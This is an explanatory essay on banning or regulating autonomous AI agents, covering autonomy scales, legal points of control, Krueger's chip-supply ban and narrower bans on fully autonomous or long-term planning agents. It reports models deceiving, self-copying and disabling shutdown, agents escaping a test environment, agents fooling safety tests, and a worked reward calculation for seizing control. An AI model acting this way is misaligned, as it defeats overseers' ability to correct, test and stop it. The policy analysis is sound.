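# Should autonomous AI agents be banned or regulated? The argument from inevitable deployment and its critics

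## What autonomous AI agents are, and what a ban could cover

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code, browsing the web or making payments, often with little human supervision. Many people expect companies and individuals to give agents more and more control, whatever the rules on their use. If that is right, it could be a reason to ban agents (or the underlying AI), regulate them, or leave them legal and adapt.

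The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. It describes a system as more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and revises its own plans, and the more directly it acts. A system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion from one instruction is therefore much more agentic than a chatbot that advises a hacker, because the chatbot's advice has no effect until a person follows it.

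Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a more precise definition to choose 30 widely used products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Among other things, they required that a system could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and could change things on a computer as well as read them. They also warn that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation when applied to software.

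### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model turns text into more text. If someone asks it how to return a pair of shoes, it produces instructions and the person does the rest. Scaffolding is the software around the model that lets it carry out the task itself. It connects the model to tools, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and runs the model repeatedly until the task ends. Toner and colleagues describe an agent for returning shoes that Google previewed in May 2024.

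The user types a request to send back last week's running shoes. The scaffolding places the request in a prompt, together with a list of tools (email search, a web browser, a calendar) and the format for calling them. The model outputs a line of text that names the email tool and the shop. This text has no effect until the scaffolding reads it, runs the search and adds the receipt to the prompt. On the next pass, the prompt contains the order number, and the model outputs an instruction to open the shop's returns page. Further passes fill in the form, check the calendar for a free morning and book the pickup. The model keeps nothing from one pass to the next, so the growing prompt serves as the agent's memory. For longer jobs, the scaffolding also saves notes to a file and loads them later. The loop stops when the output marks the task as complete, or when the scaffolding reaches a limit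 on steps or spending.

The scaffolding could also pause before submitting the form and ask the user to confirm. The developer chooses whether it does, and the same model runs in either case.

An agent can make a mistake at any step. When participants in the Georgetown workshop asked an agent to reserve a book at a particular library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. The risk of failure also grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish a twenty-step task correctly about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. Fairly small gains in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks feasible.

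Tool AI answers questions or performs bounded tasks on request and leaves decisions and actions to people. A chatbot that explains a returns policy is tool AI, but the same model inside scaffolding is an agent. Companies now sell both through the same text box. Staufer and colleagues observe that ChatGPT's interface ranges from plain question-and-answer to autonomous action on the web, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real-world consequences. Lawmakers who want to restrict agents also have to define them by how a model is run, because the model itself may be identical in a tool and an agent.

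### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person approving or directing its steps. The works discussed here most often use the five-level scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They name each level for the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they follow one request through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

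1. User as operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code. Microsoft Copilot is the authors' example of the type.
2. User as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading, and can take control of the agent's share at any time. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, belonged here in 2025 despite its name.
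3. User as consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, but asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, though there may be no way to take over directly.
4. User as approver. The agent proceeds without feedback on its plan. It stops for things it cannot settle alone, such as a password, or for a sign-off on the format of the final report.
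5. User as observer. The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. The reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback.

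Usage data give some support to the idea that an agent's autonomy can change without a change in its capability. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on millions of interactions between people and agents. In the longest sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, the company infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. The figures fit the view that autonomy is a choice, and they show people choosing more of it over those three months.

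Products usually span more than one level. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at level 1 and ChatGPT Agent, which needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, at levels 2 to 4. They put Perplexity's Comet browser at levels 4 to 5 because users can do little to steer it once a task is under way. Business software often operates at different levels during setup and use. An employee may configure a HubSpot agent at levels 1 to 3, and the finished agent then runs at level 5 whenever a change in the company's data triggers it.

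That placement seems to conflict with *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, which repeats an earlier judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The disagreement is probably about what "fully autonomous" means. An agent can run a whole task unattended and still depend on people to set the task and maintain the system, and a statute against "fully autonomous" agents would have to specify whether it covered such an agent. Scales of this kind can carry legal weight, however. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to rate companies' in-house agents, cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent that has served as a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

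### What agents can do at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the figure from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, leaving few that could help determine its limit.

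In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new test set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

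Figures from inside OpenAI show a similar unevenness. The company's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, estimates that in October agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, but in 25% at writing the code that serves a trained model to users. The company says people remain central to the work.

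Agents were already widely used outside the laboratories before these gains. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

### Where law can act

A prohibition forbids people to build, release or use a class of systems, with no way to obtain permission. Conditional regulation allows a system if those responsible for it meet conditions such as testing, licensing, identification or liability. A moratorium is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met, for instance when developers show they can control the systems. These categories can overlap, because a licensing scheme amounts to a prohibition if no applicant can obtain a licence, and a moratorium becomes permanent if nobody can meet its conditions.

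Agents are also a dual-use technology, meaning they have both beneficial and dangerous uses, often civilian and military. An agent that finds flaws in its owner's software so that engineers can repair them could find the same flaws in someone else's. A rule's effect therefore depends largely on where it applies in the chain from chip to website. The rules below illustrate each type.

| Point of control | Prohibition | Conditional rule |
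|---|---|---|
| Chips | No sale of advanced AI chips to certain buyers | Sellers need a licence, and owners register large clusters |
| Training | No training of models above a set capability | Developers above a threshold test their models and report incidents |
| Release of weights | No publication of the most capable models' parameters | Developers may publish after outside testing |
| Deployment | No sale of agents that run without user approval | Companies may offer agents that pass an assessment |
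| Use | No agents in certain tasks, such as selecting military targets | A person confirms payments and other consequential steps |
| Access to websites and services | No agents on certain services, such as banking sites | Agents identify themselves and stay within the user's permission |

Of the things a ban could target, compute, the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run models, is the furthest from the agent itself. A rule on chips or training affects every sufficiently large model, including those that people would use only as tools. A development ban applies at the training stage and prohibits the creation of systems above some capability. The AI researcher David Krueger favours this kind of ban because he thinks people will turn capable AI into agents whatever the rules on use.

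California already has a conditional rule on training. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zooming In On AI* that the Act treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and that the causes it lists include a model evading its developer's or user's control.

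Training produces a model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on sufficient hardware, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Scaffolding is also easy to obtain, since the developers of 7 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index publish theirs. Someone who combines an open-weight model with scaffolding has an agent that no company can switch off, so release is a separate point of control from deployment.

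Deployment means offering an agent to others or putting it to work in an organisation. The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents, as Dziennik.pl's *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości. Kto odpowie za błąd?* explains, so its general rules apply. Some of these rules prohibit particular practices, while others set conditions. Since August 2026, a system that deals directly with people must generally disclose that it is AI, and from December 2027, agents in recruitment, credit scoring and similar fields may have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the Act suits agents poorly. They say its accuracy measure presupposes a correct answer, which does not exist when an agent allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention. The Act also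 divides duties between the developer of a system and the organisation that deploys it, and Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) advises companies to settle this division by contract. Feng and colleagues propose a further condition, a certificate from an outside body that caps the level of autonomy at which an agent may run.

A rule can also set the user's role directly. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes. Traders that offer consumers a buying agent would have to ask, on first use, whether the consumer wants to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none. Under the five levels, a consumer who confirms everything is an approver and one who waives confirmation is close to an observer. The proposal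 permits both, but the consumer must confirm any contract that the agent's provider receives payment for proposing.

Access is the last point of control, and private companies set their own rules for it. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not permitted on the Amazon store, and in November 2025 sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but stays kept it from taking effect, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* The Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer, and on the record before them the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's systems, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Amazon can still pursue contract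 and tort claims, and it has asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported.

A draft bill from US Senator Mark Warner would instead require platforms with at least 50 million US customers to admit agents that a user has expressly authorised, provided the authority is documented, limited in scope and revocable (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Whether a website shuts agents out or admits them on conditions, it has to be able to recognise them. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifiers that a site could check, and 6 presented themselves as ordinary traffic from the Chrome browser.

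## The argument that inevitable deployment justifies a ban

David Krueger doubts that rules on deployment, use or access will hold, so he wants governments to intervene before anyone builds more capable AI. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who has worked on AI safety for over a decade. He joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023 and soon left, partly because he thought its research and testing were inadequate given the risk. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field.

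Krueger applied this view to agents in March 2026, in a Guardian article, *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026). He argues that it will be difficult to stop people from handing control to agents, because the software for turning a chatbot into an agent is open source, and so are many powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. But governments can, he says, make sure that "rogue" agents, those that slip out of human control, are not capable of threatening humanity. He wants governments to agree on enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and development.

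### The argument in steps

Krueger fills in the gaps in other articles, blog posts and interviews. Together they give the following argument:

1. People will hand control to AI agents that are capable enough to be worth using.
2. Anyone can obtain the software that turns a model into an agent, and powerful models as well, so rules on use will not prevent this.
3. Sufficiently capable agents could go rogue and threaten humanity, and that danger is unacceptable.
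4. Governments can stop the development of such AI by cutting off the supply of advanced chips.
5. Milder measures would not bring the danger down to an acceptable level.
6. Governments should therefore prohibit the development of more powerful AI.

Krueger states every step somewhere, but no single text sets them out in this order. The Guardian article contains the claims about handing over control, open software and rogue agents, but gives no method for stopping development. Three weeks later in Fortune, *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) calls for a global shutdown of advanced AI development by controlling or eliminating the chips that power it. Krueger had written in January, in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), that milder measures might reduce the risk of extinction, but not by enough.

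The argument also relies on two assumptions that Krueger leaves largely unstated. The first is that a fairly small number of rogue agents would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because the case for a ban rests on what some people will do even if most obey the rules. The second is that a ban would do less harm, including the loss of AI's benefits, than the danger it removes.

It is not entirely clear how long the ban would last. In *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), an opinion piece for Common Dreams, Krueger calls for an indefinite global pause. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, an interview for the magazine Merion West, he told Mattila that people should use the time to work out the technical and social questions to their satisfaction. The proposal is therefore a moratorium with a loosely stated end condition. It could last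 a very long time, since Krueger thinks the technical problems might take decades to solve or prove unsolvable for the current kind of AI.

### How something inevitable could be worth banning

The argument seems to contradict itself when three different claims are treated as one. If people will deploy autonomous agents whatever the law says, a ban looks pointless. Krueger also chose the name Evitable to deny that AI is inevitable, and *AI is not inevitable* (Krueger, 2025) describes the barriers to stopping it as political, not technical.

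"Inevitable" could mean that agents will arrive whatever anyone does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* treats this remark as a Silicon Valley mantra. If it were true of autonomous agents, a ban on development would fail, as would any other law meant to stop them, and governments would do better to prepare for agents than to prohibit them.

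One could instead mean that agents are inevitable unless governments pass new laws. This prediction gives governments a reason to act, but it does not favour a development ban over licensing, liability or a ban on particular uses, because any of these might be enough to change the outcome.

Krueger needs a third claim, that once people have sufficiently capable AI, they will inevitably turn it into agents, and rules on use will not stop them. Because a system has to be built before it can be deployed, a government that wants to prevent deployment therefore has to prevent the capability from being developed. Of the three claims, only this one implies that the law has to target development. It still allows that people can choose not to build the AI.

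The clearest statement of this argument is in *The real AI deploys itself* (Krueger, 2025), which warns that it will be too late to add restrictions if "real" AI arrives before society takes them seriously. Krueger uses "real AI" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts, which he distinguishes from the systems that existed when he wrote.

The Guardian article is more cautious, calling it "difficult" to stop people from handing over control. The difference affects how strong the argument is. If rules on use would certainly fail, a ban on development is the only legal way left to prevent deployment. If the rules are merely hard to enforce, they would prevent some deployment, and governments would have to compare the drawbacks of better enforcement with those of a ban.

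Even the conditional claim is not enough to justify a ban if development is as hard to stop as deployment. The competition that pushes businesses to use agents also pushes companies and countries to build more powerful models. Krueger answers that deployment requires a copy of a model and some software, while frontier development requires huge investment, government support and chips from a handful of suppliers.

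### Why people would hand over control

Krueger's main reason is competition, which he summed up for Mattila as "adopt or die". If AI makes better business decisions than people do, a company that leaves those decisions to people loses ground to companies that let AI decide, and Krueger imagines shareholders suing its managers for relying on human judgement. The owners of the winning companies get richer, but it is doubtful that they gain much power, since AI is making the decisions. Countries face similar pressure, since those that refuse AI become easier for others to exploit or attack.

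People may adopt an agent they don't trust, even if they suspect it is bad for them in the long run, because they would otherwise lose a job or a market now. Krueger compares the situation to climate change, where everyone could in principle stop burning fossil fuels but each person has a reason to continue.

*The real AI deploys itself* adds a second mechanism, in which AI speeds up its own adoption. Krueger is answering the objection that new technologies usually spread slowly, because businesses have to experiment with them and fit them into existing work, managers are slow to trust them, and regulators get in the way. He argues that experts can already remove much of this friction but are scarce, and that AI as good as the best human scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists would end the scarcity. AI companies could offer businesses a free AI consultant to plan the changeover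 and a month's free trial of an AI workforce. They could also use AI lobbyists to resist regulation, or break the rules and win customers before governments react, as Krueger says Uber did.

He allows that some friction might remain, for instance if governments restrict the experiments needed to teach AI certain skills. He also says that friction will matter for the less capable AI that precedes "real" AI, so slow adoption today would not refute him. The strongest version of his claim concerns systems better than the ones people are adopting now, so fast adoption would do little to confirm it. The competitive mechanism is easier to check against current behaviour, and a later section does so.

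### Why rules on use would fail

Krueger sees some value in regulating use. The Guardian article suggests that governments could require AI systems to have clear, limited purposes and demand evidence that the systems are fit for them. Companies could also publish overall usage statistics, which would show whether customers widely use a product for other purposes. But he objects that such rules would not reach everyone.

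Mattila asked Krueger about a stricter rule, under which a person would have to stay in the loop and AI could not control money or make certain decisions. Krueger answered that enforcing it would take "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because people can run AI software on their own computers. He expects an open version of any new type of system to appear in about a year or sooner. He sees three options for governments, which are to let people use AI as they like ("let it rip"), watch what everyone does with every computer ("lock it down"), or get rid of advanced AI and the means of producing it. He thinks the surveillance option would concentrate power dangerously and probably fail anyway.

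The remark about personal computers applies better to small models than to the most powerful ones, which need expensive hardware to run well. A government could therefore police much AI use through data centres without looking into people's homes. Krueger's point is stronger if it concerns the trend, because an open-weight model that needs a data centre this year may run on cheaper equipment later.

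Only a few actors also need to break a rule on use for some agents to escape it. Krueger gives no formula for this, but a simple one captures the idea. Suppose that N actors can each deploy a dangerous agent, and that each does so independently with probability p. The probability that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one deploys is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, the results are as follows.

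| Actors able to deploy | Chance that at least one does | Average number that do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5 |

Better enforcement helps less than one might expect. Halving each actor's probability of deploying to 0.5% would still leave about a 92% chance that at least one of 500 deploys. To bring that chance below 5%, enforcement would have to reduce each actor's probability to about one in 10,000. Cutting the number of actors from 500 to 3 would bring the chance down to about 3% with p still at 1%. Enforcement alone would have to halve p more than seven times to achieve the same result. A development ban is meant to keep the number of actors at zero.

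The formula shows that at least one actor will probably deploy, a much weaker claim than that all will. With 500 actors, about 495 would refrain. The formula also does not show that deployment would cause harm. If each deployment had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe across all 500 actors would be about 5%, though that figure depends entirely on the assumed 1%. The actors' decisions may also not be independent. If they all always made the same choice, the chance that at least one deploys would stay at 1% regardless of the number of actors.

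*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member could take a step that affects all the others. Even if every member cares only about the common good, when they all act on their own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best, because one person who overestimates its value is enough. The paper proposes a principle that discourages people from acting alone. This supports some form of collective restraint, though not necessarily a ban.

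### How large the danger has to be

Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the current course. He points to experiments in which AI systems misrepresented their goals, tried to copy themselves or disabled shutdown mechanisms, and to recent incidents that a later section examines. The Fortune article adds that developers "grow" these systems by something like trial and error rather than programming them line by line, and that researchers do not understand the result. Krueger argues that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

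Others put the danger lower, or reject it. Krueger's Common Dreams piece cites a one-in-six chance of doom as the average researcher's estimate. Paul Christiano, who used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He favours slowing down until institutions are able to stop when necessary, so one can accept the danger without supporting Krueger's ban. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) denies that a realistic understanding of the technology supports the extinction scenario. It adds that AI could help against pandemics, asteroids and climate change, so holding it back might leave people more exposed to other disasters.

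In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger argues that the risk is large and not worth taking if there is any "non-horrible" way to avoid it. This argument does not require a precise probability. It depends mostly on the assumption that a ban would not be horrible, which is the assumption he defends least.

He also has two catastrophes in mind, and they need different versions of the claim about deployment. In one, rogue agents seize power. A few might be enough, so it matters that someone will deploy them. In the other, which Krueger and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment, no agent has to rebel. Companies and governments currently serve people partly because they need people to run them, and they lose that reason as AI takes over the decisions. This requires most organisations to hand over control, and only the argument from competition, not the many-actors formula, supports the claim that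 they will.

### Stopping development at the chip supply

Krueger explains his method in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026). He argues that essentially one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind, and China's SMIC is further back. To print the circuits, TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Most of the finished chips go to data centres, which use so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide.

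Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to get rid of the chips and the factories, and other countries would follow. Governments would compensate the companies they closed and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at prices well above the market. Each country's inspectors would need ways to check that the other countries were complying. Governments might also have to watch people who had worked in the industry, in case they restarted it in secret, but Krueger says this would fall far short of mass surveillance. He thinks consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years.

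Having few developers would not help much by itself. If three developers each had a 90% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 99.9%. The plan therefore takes away the means of development instead of relying on developers' restraint. It also goes further than the Guardian article, which proposes limits on capability. Those limits could leave today's agents running, whereas removing the chips would take away most of the computing power that runs them.

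Krueger acknowledges that the plan gets weaker with time, as factories spread, more chips circulate, and open-weight models improve. Escaped models would be a further problem, because a pause on development would not stop them from improving themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, Krueger argued in online comments that the company should have to show, with very high confidence, that no copy of the weights had left its servers.

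### Why Krueger thinks stopping is easier than regulating

Krueger (2026) argues in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that stopping AI is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than safety testing or rules on use. Many people propose these measures as the realistic alternative to a ban, which they consider too ambitious. Krueger compares two agreements between the United States and China. One stops AI by dismantling the chip supply, and the other lets it proceed in authorised directions. He gives three reasons for preferring the first.

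Monitoring hardware is easier when none is allowed. If AI development continues, the United States and China each have to be sure that the other is not using a significant share of the world's computing power for something forbidden, while factories keep producing more chips. If a shipment of chips went missing in the United States, China would have to believe that the Americans had really lost it, or the agreement might collapse. The two countries could allow existing models to run and forbid further training, but people can use existing models to automate research and build better tools. The countries could also restrict what people ask the models, but a user might split a forbidden request into several permitted ones.

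The two sides would also have to agree on standards and keep updating them. No set of tests can yet show that a system will not go rogue, and a developer can design a system to fool any particular test. Each government would prefer tests that favour its own AI, and the two governments may disagree about what counts as safe. Negotiations can fail at any point that calls for judgement.

Finally, a ban on the hardware leaves more time to respond to a violation. A country that already has chips and powerful models can leave the agreement and start using them. Training a new model might take months, but adapting an existing one could take days, and using it in a forbidden way could take seconds. If the factories no longer existed, a violator would have to rebuild the supply chain first, and Krueger thinks this would probably give other countries years to negotiate.

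These are reasons to think that a ban would be easier to enforce once countries had adopted it. Krueger sets aside the difficulty of getting them to adopt it, because he thinks people should first settle what ought to happen. In the comments under *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*, a reader objected that breaking an agreement is also a political choice, so if one may assume the political will to adopt a ban, one may also assume the will to comply with regulation. Krueger called this a good point and suggested imagining a magic wand that gets a policy adopted but does not control how people behave afterwards.

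The reader replied that someone could still coherently prefer regulation if its other advantages outweighed the enforcement problems. That seems right, because Krueger grants that regulation may capture more of AI's benefits. He says this is irrelevant if regulation is unworkable, but he has argued only that it is harder to enforce. In response to Manheim (2026), in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, Krueger also clarified that he does not see stopping and regulating as rivals. He thinks a halt is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly, since countries could then regulate without fear of falling behind.

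The plan still faces considerable political difficulty because it would require the country that leads in AI to give up its lead. Krueger expects opinion to change quickly once people take the danger seriously, and there has been some movement. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Even if the bill passed, Krueger's plan would still need China's agreement.

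## Proposals to ban only the most dangerous agents

Krueger's ban would cover tools as well as agents. Other researchers, and some legislators, want to ban certain agents and allow the rest. They mostly regard full autonomy as something developers choose to build, and which the law can therefore prohibit. They disagree about whether a ban should depend on how much control people give up, how far ahead an agent plans, or whether a system has particular dangerous abilities, such as improving AI without human help.

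Krueger's worry about rules on use applies to several of these proposals. If someone can turn a permitted model into a forbidden agent by changing the software around it, a narrow ban will be about as hard to enforce as a rule on use.

### Banning full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues wrote it at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. The right-hand column below applies their levels to returning a pair of shoes.

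| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing except its own text | The program displays the model's advice about returns |
| Router | Which path the program takes | The model labels a message "return" or "exchange", and ordinary code does the rest |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model chooses the email search and the search words |
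| Multi-step agent | What happens next and when to stop | The model goes from the receipt to the returns form to the pickup, using tools the developer supplied |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model finds no suitable tool, so it writes a program to deal with the shop's website and runs it |

People still decide which functions exist at the fourth level, but Mitchell and colleagues list the system alone as being in control at the fifth.

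This scale measures something different from the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the user's role. A coding agent that writes its own programs but asks the user to approve each command would be near the top of the Hugging Face scale, while its user would still be an approver. Coding agents write and run new code, usually within permissions that the user can widen. Whether they act "beyond predefined constraints" and so count as fully autonomous depends on how firm those permissions must be to count as constraints, which the definition does not specify.

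To support the ban, Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified the values that people appeal to, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy, and considered how each is affected as the system takes more control. For example, language models produce false statements that look correct, and the consequences get worse at each level of control. A model that only calls tools may pick the wrong one. In a multi-step agent, one error leads to others, and an agent that writes its own code may do something wholly unrelated to what people wanted.

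Some benefits grow with autonomy too. An agent that guides a blind person through a busy staircase is more useful the less guidance it needs. But independence also makes it easier for employers to replace staff with agents. The paper's main concern is safety, partly because one failure can cause others. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent and has it send out confidential information can use that information to damage the victim's finances or reputation and to find more victims.

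Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risk rises with the control a user gives up, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They base this on descriptions of products and do not compare rates of harm at different levels of autonomy. Their conclusion seems plausible when other factors are equal, but often they are not. The unsupervised calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe is less dangerous than a closely supervised agent with access to a company's bank account. This suggests that a law should restrict what agents can access, not how independently they run.

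One reply is that code is an unusually general tool. A developer can limit an ordinary agent by withholding a function, such as the one that sends money, but an agent that can write and run any program might build that function itself. This is a good reason to treat code execution as a special case, though it is weaker where the computer's permissions would block the program.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) draws the line by who chooses the goal. It borrows a three-level scale from 1990. Systems at level 1 achieve objectives people set, those at level 2 also adapt to changes in their surroundings, and those at level 3 develop their own objectives. The paper defines "fully autonomous" as level 3 without responsible human oversight. An agent that works unattended for a week on an assigned task is therefore not fully autonomous by this definition,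 though it might be by Mitchell's.

Their main reason is that a system that replaces its assigned goal could settle on one that is disastrous for humanity. They also argue that AI trained on human data picks up human faults such as prejudice and deception, and that some of these may surface only after deployment. They cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) as evidence that models already modify their goals. The experiments are better evidence of deception than of new goals, because the researchers generally gave the models a goal and watched how the models pursued it.

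Adewumi and colleagues question Riesen's (2022) moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. They ask whose laws these would be and how anyone would verify the reliability. Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed fully autonomous AI based on existing machine learning methods. Adewumi and colleagues argue that such AI would inherit the weaknesses of those methods, and note that Liu's group itself identified a risk of systems meeting their performance goals while making incorrect decisions. Others might accept a ban that expires once the technology improves, but Adewumi and colleagues reject a time limit because they think some of their arguments will always hold.

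A more serious difficulty comes from one of the paper's own examples. The paper says that autonomous weapons at level 2, without responsible oversight, would be enough to pose an existential threat. Such weapons would not choose their own objectives, so a ban on fully autonomous AI as the paper defines it would not cover them. The paper's broader demand for human oversight would cover them, but then oversight would provide most of the protection, and a law would have to specify what counts as responsible oversight for systems at every level.

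### Long-term planners that cannot be safely tested

Many proposals for regulating AI let a developer build a system and then require tests before its release. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024) that this is the wrong approach for one class of agents. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

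These proposals concern long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to favour those they predict will better serve a given goal over a long period. The category includes systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results, if the training favours results over a long period. It also includes systems trained to imitate such agents, but not those trained only to imitate people.

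The danger comes from the planning itself, because people can change an agent's reward or switch it off. A plan that removes their control may therefore produce more reward in the long run than one that leaves them in charge. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 points a day by doing its job. It could instead spend 30 days earning nothing while trying to take control of its reward. If it succeeds, it earns 1 point a day from then on, and if it fails, people shut it down. The table gives the expected points from each plan.

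| Planning horizon | Doing the job | Seizing control, 90% chance of success | Seizing control, 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 90 | 63 | 66.5 |
| 1,000 days | 900 | 873 | 921.5 |

Over 100 days, the agent does better by doing its job than by trying to take control, however likely the attempt is to succeed. Over 1,000 days, it does better by doing its job if its chance of success is 90%, but by trying to take control if the chance is 95%. Its goal is the same in both cases. A developer who tested the less capable version would see it cooperate and would learn little about how the more capable version would behave.

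Testing the more capable version is dangerous if the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control. Without such an opportunity, good behaviour reveals little about what the agent would do if it had one. An agent that can tell a test from ordinary use might also behave well only in the test. If a dangerous agent is as likely to pass as a safe one, a pass is no evidence of safety.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building long-term planning agents above some level of capability, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They would leave other kinds of AI to ordinary regulation. Their proposal is a development ban like Krueger's, but it covers only one design.

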